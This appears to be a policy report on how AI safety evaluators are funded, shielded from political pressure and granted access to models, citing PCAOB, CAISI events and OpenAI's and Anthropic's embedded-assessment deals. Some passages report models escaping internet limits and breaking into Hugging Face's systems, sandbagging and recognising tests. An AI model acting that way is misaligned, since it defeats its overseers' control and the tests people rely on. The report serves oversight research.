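| UK "skilled person" reviews | The firm under review | The firm | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the firm |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and the motor industry | The institute | The institute's own committees |
| Company-funded trust | One company | Trustees | The trust holds the reviewers' contracts |
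| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator | Usually the developer and evaluator, by agreement |
| Taxes | The public | The government | The government |

People cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies, more often than any other precedent for AI. Its income is steady because companies that don't pay its fee face legal action. But the fee funds only the oversight, and companies still pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the idea was not adopted. The PCAOB is a good model for collecting money and inspecting auditors' work, but a poor one for separating auditors from their clients.

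Drug-review fees come closer to doing that. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's review of their clinical trials. A company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't seek approval from another American regulator. But the company still runs the trials, and the FDA judges the evidence it submits. The same arrangement for AI would probably fund a government institute to review developers' own tests rather than evaluate their systems independently.

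The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, can require a firm to undergo a review by an independent expert, known as a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the FCA can choose the expert itself. This is a cheap and simple way to take the choice away from the firm, because nobody has to build a fund. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the triggers for a review would have to be defined and that the review would happen after the fact. Such reviews therefore seem better suited to investigating an AI company after an incident than to checking every model before release.

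The Health Effects Institute studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers around the world. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors and of each other. This arrangement is a promising way to pay for AI test methods, which all developers can use. It is a weaker precedent for judging a single product, because a finding about exhaust fumes affects every manufacturer, while a finding that one AI model is dangerous mostly hurts its developer.

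The Oversight Board hears appeals about content on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million to cover six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone can end one. Meta can't take back money it has already given, so members are fairly well protected from punishment for a single decision. That protection is weaker in the long run because the board relies entirely on Meta to add money to the trust. A trust for AI evaluators would have the same weakness unless it was large enough to cover its costs from investment income.

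Charitable funding removes evaluators' direct financial link to developers, but critics doubt that it removes indirect links. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the financial and career ties around the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluation. According to the paper, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of the evaluator Guidelight previously worked at OpenAI and at the charity Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust oil industry safety inspectors with similar connections to BP and Shell.

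The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, but Bak-Coleman maps connections without showing that any of them changed a finding. It is also hard to say which way any bias would run, since a donor with shares in a developer may prefer reassuring results and one who gives because of fears about AI may prefer alarming ones. Relying on a single donor is a simpler problem. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists two gifts from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, $8.5 million in April 2025 and about $22.7 million in October 2026. Publishing the list helps readers judge Epoch's work on AI benchmarks and trends, but a research group would find it hard to replace a donor that gives that much.

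Funding the evaluator through taxes ends its reliance on developers' money but makes it dependent on ministers and the public budget. Kalkar and colleagues prefer to charge the companies, because the companies create the risks and profit from them. They cite Shavell's (1983) economic argument that those who carry out a risky activity know the most about its dangers but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. A compulsory fee deals with the underspending, and an outside evaluator reduces the company's advantage in knowledge.

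Brundage and colleagues also list insurers as possible payers, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Insurer funding would work best for harms that insurers haven't excluded from their policies. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence about alternative payment models to recommend one.

### The pooled fund and the clearinghouse

Kalkar and colleagues recommend a compulsory fund that pays for evaluations by independent verification organizations. A public or nonprofit body would approve evaluators and inspect their work. A separately governed administrator, operating under that body, would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund. Another publicly accountable body would approve its fees and budget, and outside accountants would audit it every year.

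The law would require a developer that is about to release a new model to pay a fee in advance. The fee would depend on the expected workload, the complexity of the assessment, the access it requires and how much the model has changed. Smaller firms would pay less, an idea that Kalkar and colleagues take from the International Accord, under which clothing brands jointly pay for safety programs in garment factories.

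The administrator would then invite bids, each with a plan of what the evaluator would test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bids with inadequate methods, security, expertise or staffing, and compare prices only among the rest. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work or choose competitively. The developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but it couldn't choose the evaluator.

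The winning evaluator would be paid in stages, for example after collecting the data, after handing over evidence that others can inspect, and after submitting the final assessment. It would get no extra money for a favorable result or for finding more failures. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings.

The money would be split among five accounts. The main one would pay for the evaluations. A protected reserve would cover repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto its use. A third would fund grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators. The fourth would pay for public reports and the fifth for administration, including appeals.

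Like the Gujarat system, this plan has central payment and outside assignment, but it doesn't pay evaluators directly for accuracy. Instead, inspections of their work would affect their future assignments. That seems sensible while nobody can measure accuracy well, although it leaves out the one part of the Gujarat package with some separate evidence behind it. Paying evaluators to follow an approved plan may also make them reluctant to pursue something strange they notice halfway through. Kalkar and colleagues allow changes that the evaluator documents and justifies, which helps if the fund also pays for the extra days.

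The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse with many of the same functions, a federal body that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits and distribute money from industry. The federation would have preferred independent federal agencies to do the oversight directly, but argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened their independence and expertise. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove the leaders of independent agencies. The federation therefore wants private auditors to do the technical work under government oversight.

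The main financial difference is that the federation's fee is voluntary. Congress might find this easier to pass, but the developers most worried about what an auditor would find have the best reason to stay out and not pay. The scheme could still work if big customers or insurers insisted on audits from the clearinghouse. Otherwise, the compulsory version looks considerably stronger.

Cost is a weak objection to either plan for frontier models. Stein and colleagues estimate that the most intensive tests would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. At an assumed $25,000 per person-month, that is $1 million to $10 million. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The objection is stronger for a small employer that uses a hiring tool, and Kalkar and colleagues want companies that merely use AI to contribute as their plan grows. A sliding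 scale reduces the problem, but others then have to make up the difference.

An evaluator that has already worked with a developer's systems can start quickly and may notice what has changed, whereas a newcomer has to learn them from scratch. Frequent rotation wastes this knowledge, but long engagements let evaluators become friendly with the people they are judging. One compromise could be to assign an evaluator for a fixed period, perhaps two or three years, which the developer can't end or renew. Gujarat tried a version of this with a three-year limit on auditors, but it failed because the plant still chose the next auditor.

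The fund could also be captured. Under issuer-pays, a developer has to influence its evaluators one at a time, but anyone who gained control of the allocation committee could influence every assignment. Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies, bidders and suppliers from voting, and require members to disclose conflicts of interest and step aside when they have one. Finding people who meet these conditions and understand AI evaluation won't be easy, because experts often move between developers, charities and evaluators. Even so, a committee that has to publish its rules and assignments is easier to monitor than dozens of private contracts.

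Developers could set up a voluntary pool without waiting for a law, but competitors who combine their money may run into antitrust rules. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites a precedent for avoiding this problem in the AI Safety Fund, which an outside organization, the Meridian Institute, initially ran. The plan would also require assessors to have strong internal security and a record of testing AI systems for weaknesses. These conditions are reasonable but favor established groups, so a pool that adopted them would need something like the grants for newcomers that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

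### Where evaluators get their money now

None of these funds exists yet. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. The main groups have chosen quite different mixes.

METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR and its peers, and thinks their donors' investments might fail it.

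METR accepts a large number of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using their models. It needs them for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR can't spend them on salaries, but replacing them would cost money, and they come from the companies it evaluates. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, has a similar policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Both policies make sense because an evaluator can't test a model without running it, but a pooled fund could buy the tokens instead.

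Apollo Research charges its clients. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and states that the group will generally ask for market rates until the field develops better arrangements. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't work on its evaluation. These rules protect each individual assessment fairly well, but they can't remove the incentive in the 90%-and-50% example, because a developer that dislikes a report can still hire someone else next time. Charging clients does let Apollo grow with demand without needing to please donors.

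The clearest rule associated with the nonprofit Transluce is that evaluators should step aside if they or their immediate family directly hold equity in the company under evaluation. It comes from 2025 guidance whose lead author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse it. The rule matters more as developers become more valuable, because many of the people qualified to evaluate them used to work for them and received shares. It covers only personal holdings, not the investments of an evaluator's donors.

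Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is the furthest from the independent model. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team that tests Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet.

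Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, which gives it some protection that a small nonprofit lacks. Its other business with Anthropic is more worrying. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies have also set up a joint business group to develop AI products for regulated industries and government, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture, Anthropic to Jointly Develop Public Sector AI Offerings*. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

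Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advisory services or repairs to the companies they evaluate, following the limits American law placed on financial auditors in 2002. Accenture's joint venture sells to outside customers, so it isn't exactly what they would ban, but it creates much the same conflict. Anthropic said in October 2026 that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass that test, because a firm can have a great deal to lose from a client's bad news without depending on the client. A stricter test would be based on how much other business the evaluator does with the developer, and would require both to publish the figure.

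## Political independence of government evaluators

Funding an evaluator from taxes protects it from pressure by developers but exposes it to pressure from ministers. A government evaluator is politically independent if it can choose its methods, reach its findings and publish them without approval from anyone who gains or loses by the result. Politicians often have a stake in the result, as developers do. A minister who has just courted a company's investment would like a reassuring report, and one who is in a dispute with the company may prefer a damning one.

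A public evaluator can be independent in this sense and still be accountable to elected officials, as it should be. Ministers should be able to set its budget, tell it to test for biological weapons risks first, and question its director when a test goes wrong. They should also be able to read a worrying report and still allow the model to be sold, because weighing risks against benefits is their job. But they shouldn't be able to have the worrying findings removed from the report, since voters then couldn't judge the decision.

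Legitimate direction is harder to distinguish from political interference when officials tell an evaluator to drop a subject. The instruction is ordinary priority-setting if it comes before the work starts, but it suppresses a finding if staff have already run the test and got an awkward result.

### CAISSI from 2023 to 2026

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The center stayed within NIST and kept testing models. A new government is entitled to change a body's emphasis in this way.

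In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the center's director and lost the post within days, before he could produce a finding that anyone might object to. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Mitchell's sources said instead that Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

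In May 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the U.S. government had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the web page about the agreements the same month without explanation.

On June 2, Trump signed the executive order on classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The order, reproduced by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and has them consult the commerce secretary. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*,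 which summarizes the Journal's report, adds that the center would probably continue testing models internally.

The pause was partial. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on July 17, found that the Chinese model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. That month, the center and UK AISI also released a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

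Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Raman is also an under secretary of commerce (NIST, 2026), so the center's acting head is a senior official of the department that promotes American business.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. On June 26 Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, asking them to let the center publish as much of its research as possible. On August 13 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. Khanna refers to Fall's resignation but also cites reports that the White House ousted him, so the letter doesn't settle whether Fall chose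 to leave.

By October the center had its present name, which follows Trump's decision to rename AI "Super Intelligence". That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news website The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In April, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News cited two anonymous former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

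### Two readings of the move

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House would politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that someone might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Evaluators could also face pressure to make their findings harsher, because a rival developer would welcome bad results for Claude, and an administration in open dispute with Anthropic might too.

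Others expect the center to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the people who make decisions about AI. This argument has some merit, because sound findings do little good if those people don't read them. Transformer describes how the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, earlier in 2026. The center seems to have tested the technology only days before, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision. Senior White House staff, cabinet members and several business leaders were the ones who influenced it.

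However, the center could advise the White House without taking orders from it. In Britain, Jade Leung is both chief technology officer of UK AISI and the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute still publishes findings about named products. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes that US law make the center's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could also submit threat assessments for the president's daily intelligence briefing.

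The American plan differs because Cairncross helped order the pause in publication and would now also supervise the center's senior staff. This makes the critics' reading more convincing on publication. The evidence for altered findings is much weaker. Outsiders can't check for alterations while the reports are unpublished, which is a good reason to publish them.

### Which findings need to be secret

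National security is a serious reason to withhold some results. The Journal linked the June order to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Publishing how testers got a model to write a working attack would help attackers, and publishing an unfixed flaw puts the model's users at risk.

This reason justifies withholding much less than a whole report. The classified tests in the executive order concern cyber capabilities, and according to Budd, the NSA's director decides when to share those results with developers and researchers. NIST defines CAISSI's job as leading unclassified evaluations. Officials can reasonably withhold attack methods, test questions and unfixed flaws, and perhaps, for a few months, the exact skill of an unreleased model. They would struggle to justify withholding a general ranking of models or a list of the companies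 that have agreed to testing. Developers publish some of this information themselves. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

Secrecy is also a poor explanation for which findings the center published in the summer of 2026. It released cyber and biological findings about GLM-5.2, although those are the most dangerous subjects. Yet according to Khanna, it stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which could hardly help an attacker. The center could argue that its GLM-5.2 report revealed little because anyone can download and test the model, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might reveal a great deal. That would justify treating the two kinds of model differently, but it wouldn't explain the missing propaganda results. The center may have stopped running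 those tests, in which case officials changed its priorities rather than suppressing results. Khanna's letter doesn't establish which happened.

Rivalry between offices may explain part of the pause, since an office that publishes well-regarded reports is harder to push aside. According to Gizmodo, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order was giving a new group work that the center already did.

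### The legal footing of the British and European bodies

Neither UK AISI nor the EU AI Office is legally independent, since both are parts of a government. British ministers set up UK AISI in 2023 without an act of Parliament. They later changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and moved it from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office. They could probably replace its director or stop its reports as easily as the Trump administration did with CAISI.

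Ministers have so far had little reason to silence the UK AI Security Institute. Transformer judges that it has more influence across government than its American counterpart. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. An evaluator can evidently work closely with intelligence agencies and still publish. But this arrangement depends on ministers continuing to find the institute useful, and no law would stop a future government that disliked its findings from silencing it.

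The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024, and the AI Act then made the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models and required it to do so through the Office. A commissioner who wanted to end that work would have to persuade the European Parliament and the member states to change the law.

The EU AI Act protects the task of evaluation better than the staff who carry it out. The AI Office's staff answer to European commissioners, who also want the European AI industry to succeed. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which shields the Office from pressure by those governments but not by the commissioners themselves.

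### Testing the protections against the events

Several proposals would make CAISSI harder to interfere with, and the events since 2025 are a reasonable test of them.

The center's current duties aren't written into law, but the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June 2026, would change that. On its own, such a law would mostly have prevented the less damaging events. It could have stopped both renamings and, if it had named the one official to whom the director reports, the plan for White House officials to help manage the center. It wouldn't by itself have protected Burns or the public reports, and an informal request to keep the White House informed is hard to forbid.

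Some lawmakers also want to move the center, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that one draft bill would take it out of NIST but keep it in the department, and that others have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. A move would not have prevented the pause in publication, since a White House official can pressure any department. Moving the center to the War Department would also create a conflict of interest, because that department has declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

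A fixed five-year term for the director, with dismissal only for misconduct, would have protected Burns if Transformer's account is right. It wouldn't have if Mitchell's is right, because Burns hadn't properly started and a term doesn't protect someone who has yet to take office. It's just as uncertain whether a term would have protected Fall, because it can stop a president from ousting a director but can't stop the director from resigning. It would also help if the law made a career deputy the automatic acting head, so that a vacancy didn't put a political appointee in charge. Courts might not uphold the fixed term, because the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision leaves any such limit on dismissals open to challenge.

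Multi-year funding guards an evaluator against having its budget cut the year after it publishes something unwelcome. It would have prevented none of the events, because none involved a budget cut. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a five-year authorization. Authorization only permits spending, though, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year unless it also passed the multi-year appropriation that the federation recommends.

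**A duty to publish** would have made the most difference of the five protections. Congress could require a public summary of every completed evaluation within, say, 90 days. Officials could withhold only listed kinds of detail, such as attack methods and unfixed flaws, and would have to give a congressional committee written reasons each time. The June order would then have been unlawful except where it fell within one of those exceptions. The duty could also have kept the testing agreements online and made public any propaganda results that staff already had.

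The wording of a duty to publish would matter. Trump's AI Action Plan told the center to publish its evaluations of Chinese models for censorship "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge. A strict duty, however, might lead some American developers to stop voluntarily handing over unreleased models, because a bad report would be certain to come out. Congress could reduce that risk by starting the 90 days at the model's release. The federation's memo proposes only an annual report to Congress on performance and risks, a requirement officials could meet without publishing any evaluations.

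The memo also proposes a review after three years by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and a study of the center's scientific rigor by the National Academies. About seven months passed between Burns's removal and the Associated Press story, so a three-year review would have come far too late.

Khanna, as a member of the minority party, could only ask Lutnick for answers by September 1. A standing board whose members had security clearances could have read the unpublished reports, compared them with the public versions to find out whether anyone was altering findings, and told Congress about any differences. It couldn't have reversed the June order or kept a director in office. The president shouldn't appoint the board's members, because the White House could then replace them as easily as it replaced the center's directors.

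The EU has something similar in the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to a serious risk from a model. But the panel's job is to monitor models, and it has no specific duty to check whether commissioners have withheld any of the Office's findings.

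## Access to models and the right to publish

Developers mostly decide what outsiders can see, so even a government evaluator with a protected director and a legal duty to publish could have little to report. Private evaluators have the same problem. An evaluator's access limits the conclusions it can reach, and others can check those conclusions only as far as the evaluator is free to publish. Contracts with developers usually determine both access and publication rights, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts.

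### Five kinds of access

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A conclusion it can support | A conclusion it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the finished model | The product that customers use | The product gives dangerous instructions in answer to certain requests | The model doesn't know how to make the weapon |
| Versions without safeguards | A model that answers any request, however harmful | The model knows how to make the weapon | The public version's filters would stop a determined user |
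| Model internals | The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the activity inside the model as it works | The model probably recognized that it was taking a test | A particular part of its training caused this |
| Training records | Saved versions from different stages, training data and the scores the model earned | Training rewarded the model for misleading people | Staff noticed the problem and dealt with it |
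| Staff interviews and internal documents | Explanations, incident reports and safety procedures | The company followed its own procedure after a warning | The model itself is safe |

Testers checking whether a model has dangerous knowledge often need access to it both with and without its safeguards, because when it refuses to answer, a filter may be blocking the answer or the model may not know it. OpenAI gave biosafety and cybersecurity testers both versions of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Several other groups could read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text it writes while working on a problem. Reading it can expose "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

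Outside assessors can sometimes review a developer's documents instead of running tests themselves. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its gpt-oss models might become if someone downloaded the weights, which are public, and retrained them to do harm. Few outsiders have the equipment for such experiments, so assessors reviewed the company's methods and results, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments. Such a review can find a bad method, but it is weaker evidence than a second team getting the same result.

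The table lists kinds of access roughly from least to most, but an evaluator can have one near the bottom without having those above it. Working in a developer's office, for example, doesn't guarantee deep access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI's models had got around limits on their internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and the research group Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, but they couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

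### The argument for access throughout development

Apollo Research argued in a September 2026 essay that tests of the finished model come too late. The first three premises below come from that essay, and the other two come from Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026).

1. Some of the worst failures could happen inside the company, long before release.
2. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model.
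3. Models increasingly recognize tests and may behave better during them.
4. A model that hides unwanted aims may show them more plainly partway through training than at the end.
5. Developers have little commercial reason to search for hidden aims, and outsiders have little reason to take their word that none exist.

Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees while the developer is still training and using the model internally.

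The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for the first two premises. It began during internal testing, and weak internal controls allowed it, so even a perfect test of the finished product would have missed it. There is also direct evidence that models recognize tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found strong awareness of evaluation and some strategic underperformance.

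The claim about training is the least certain. Apollo reasons that a model can keep an unwanted aim hidden from testers of the final version only if it chooses well when to act on it and its reasoning is too obscure to interpret. A good final test could catch a model that fails at either, while earlier tests wouldn't help with one that meets both conditions from the start of training. Earlier access therefore matters for models that meet both by the end of training but not at the start. Apollo says it is very uncertain how common these cases are, though it thinks they are likely, and argues that even a plausible risk justifies starting now. This is reasonable, because the methods will take a long time to develop and evaluators can't develop them without some access to training.

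Apollo concedes that developers already look for faults that spoil the product, so outsiders would add most where a fault doesn't hurt sales.

Even if all five premises are true, they don't quite establish that evaluators need all the access an employee has. An evaluator could address most of them with early copies of the model, training records and a look at the company's monitoring. Apollo itself proposes expanding access gradually, first letting evaluators test saved versions of the model and later letting them inspect training data. It also wants "process reviews", in which the developer logs what staff noticed during training and what they changed in response. Such a log would be useful because a series of sensible fixes can teach a model to look better without making it better, and nobody would see this from the final version alone.

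The better argument for broad access is that an evaluator limited to a fixed list of documents finds only the problems that the list's author anticipated. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to find "unknown unknowns". Still, narrow access can achieve a lot. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks probing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

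### Security, secrets and familiarity

Each outsider given deep access to a model could steal it or leak its flaws. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators are easier to control on site than remotely, because they use the developer's machines. This is a good argument for embedding evaluators over giving them deep remote access. But it doesn't show that embedding is as secure as keeping outsiders away, so what the evaluators find has to be worth the extra risk.

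Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators remember what they learn. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as a better training algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. To protect information that is easy to pass on, it has to rely mostly on nondisclosure agreements and on "cooling-off" periods before an evaluator can join a rival. It can also start by giving evaluators access to an old training run, whose secrets are less valuable. Financial auditors and chip factories routinely handle competitors' secrets, so the problem isn't hopeless. But an evaluator is most useful when it can compare several developers, which means it will know secrets from all of them.

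Developers also worry about the time their staff would spend on an assessment. Apollo points out that an assessment during training needn't delay a release, whereas a test of the final version usually does. Engineers still have to answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues accept that this may displace other work.

Embedded evaluators may also grow close to the people they assess. They rely on the developer's staff every day for explanations and help, and may find it awkward to write that a friendly colleague's monitoring system doesn't work. Some may want a job with the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, which deal with the jobs but not the friendships. Charnock and colleagues would make assessments continuous because AI systems change so fast, but this would give friendships more time to form. An evaluator could rotate its people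 through the developer's office every few months and have someone who never worked there review their conclusions, though it would lose some knowledge of the developer's systems with each rotation.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is an example of how close an assessor and a developer can get. Mowshowitz relays a report that before OpenAI made Goodfire one of its embedded assessors, it considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Turning down the purchase is some evidence of independence. However, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

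### The first embedded agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" soon afterwards. Anthropic's arrangement with METR began the next month. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

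| Developer and evaluator | People and time | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | A team, under Amodei's commitment to an ongoing arrangement | Employee-like access |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments, with only a preliminary agreement on the second | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then its monitoring |
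| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Interpretability researchers, who will publish as the work proceeds | Models' inner workings during training |

The main difference is that Anthropic's arrangement starts with general access, while OpenAI's start with a question, and OpenAI then grants the access it thinks the work needs. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the selected training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with selected tests, a large number of transcripts and safety documents. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked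 for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are proper grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could also use them to exclude a harsh critic. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Evaluators' right to publish has improved since 2025. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required evaluators to submit research publications for written approval, and the contract terms were confidential. An evaluator under such a contract might have been unable to explain why its report lacked detail. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's new terms let OpenAI request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is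 unfavorable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap because the case for embedding depends largely on the risks of models the public can't yet use. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its developers, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. The rule would be easier to defend if it expired after a fixed time, because some internal models may never be released.

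A developer may reasonably want to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Repairs need a deadline, or a slow one could delay the report indefinitely.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report, but if an employee says the monitoring often fails, Apollo can't publish that without other evidence or OpenAI's consent. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic should make it easier to talk to staff, but it doesn't by itself settle what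 METR can publish from those conversations.

Transluce takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This process offers protection against a manager who wants to hide a problem, but less protection against a decision by the organization as a whole. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators eventually take serious unresolved problems to a government body.

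Apollo's and Transluce's agreements both allow them to explain publicly the conditions of their work and how redactions affected it. Transluce has already used this right to state that its access is not comparable to an employee's. This may be the most useful clause in the agreements, because it lets readers discount a weak assessment even when they can't see the evidence.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's account

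Critics quickly compared these terms with what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage employees from quietly reporting problems.

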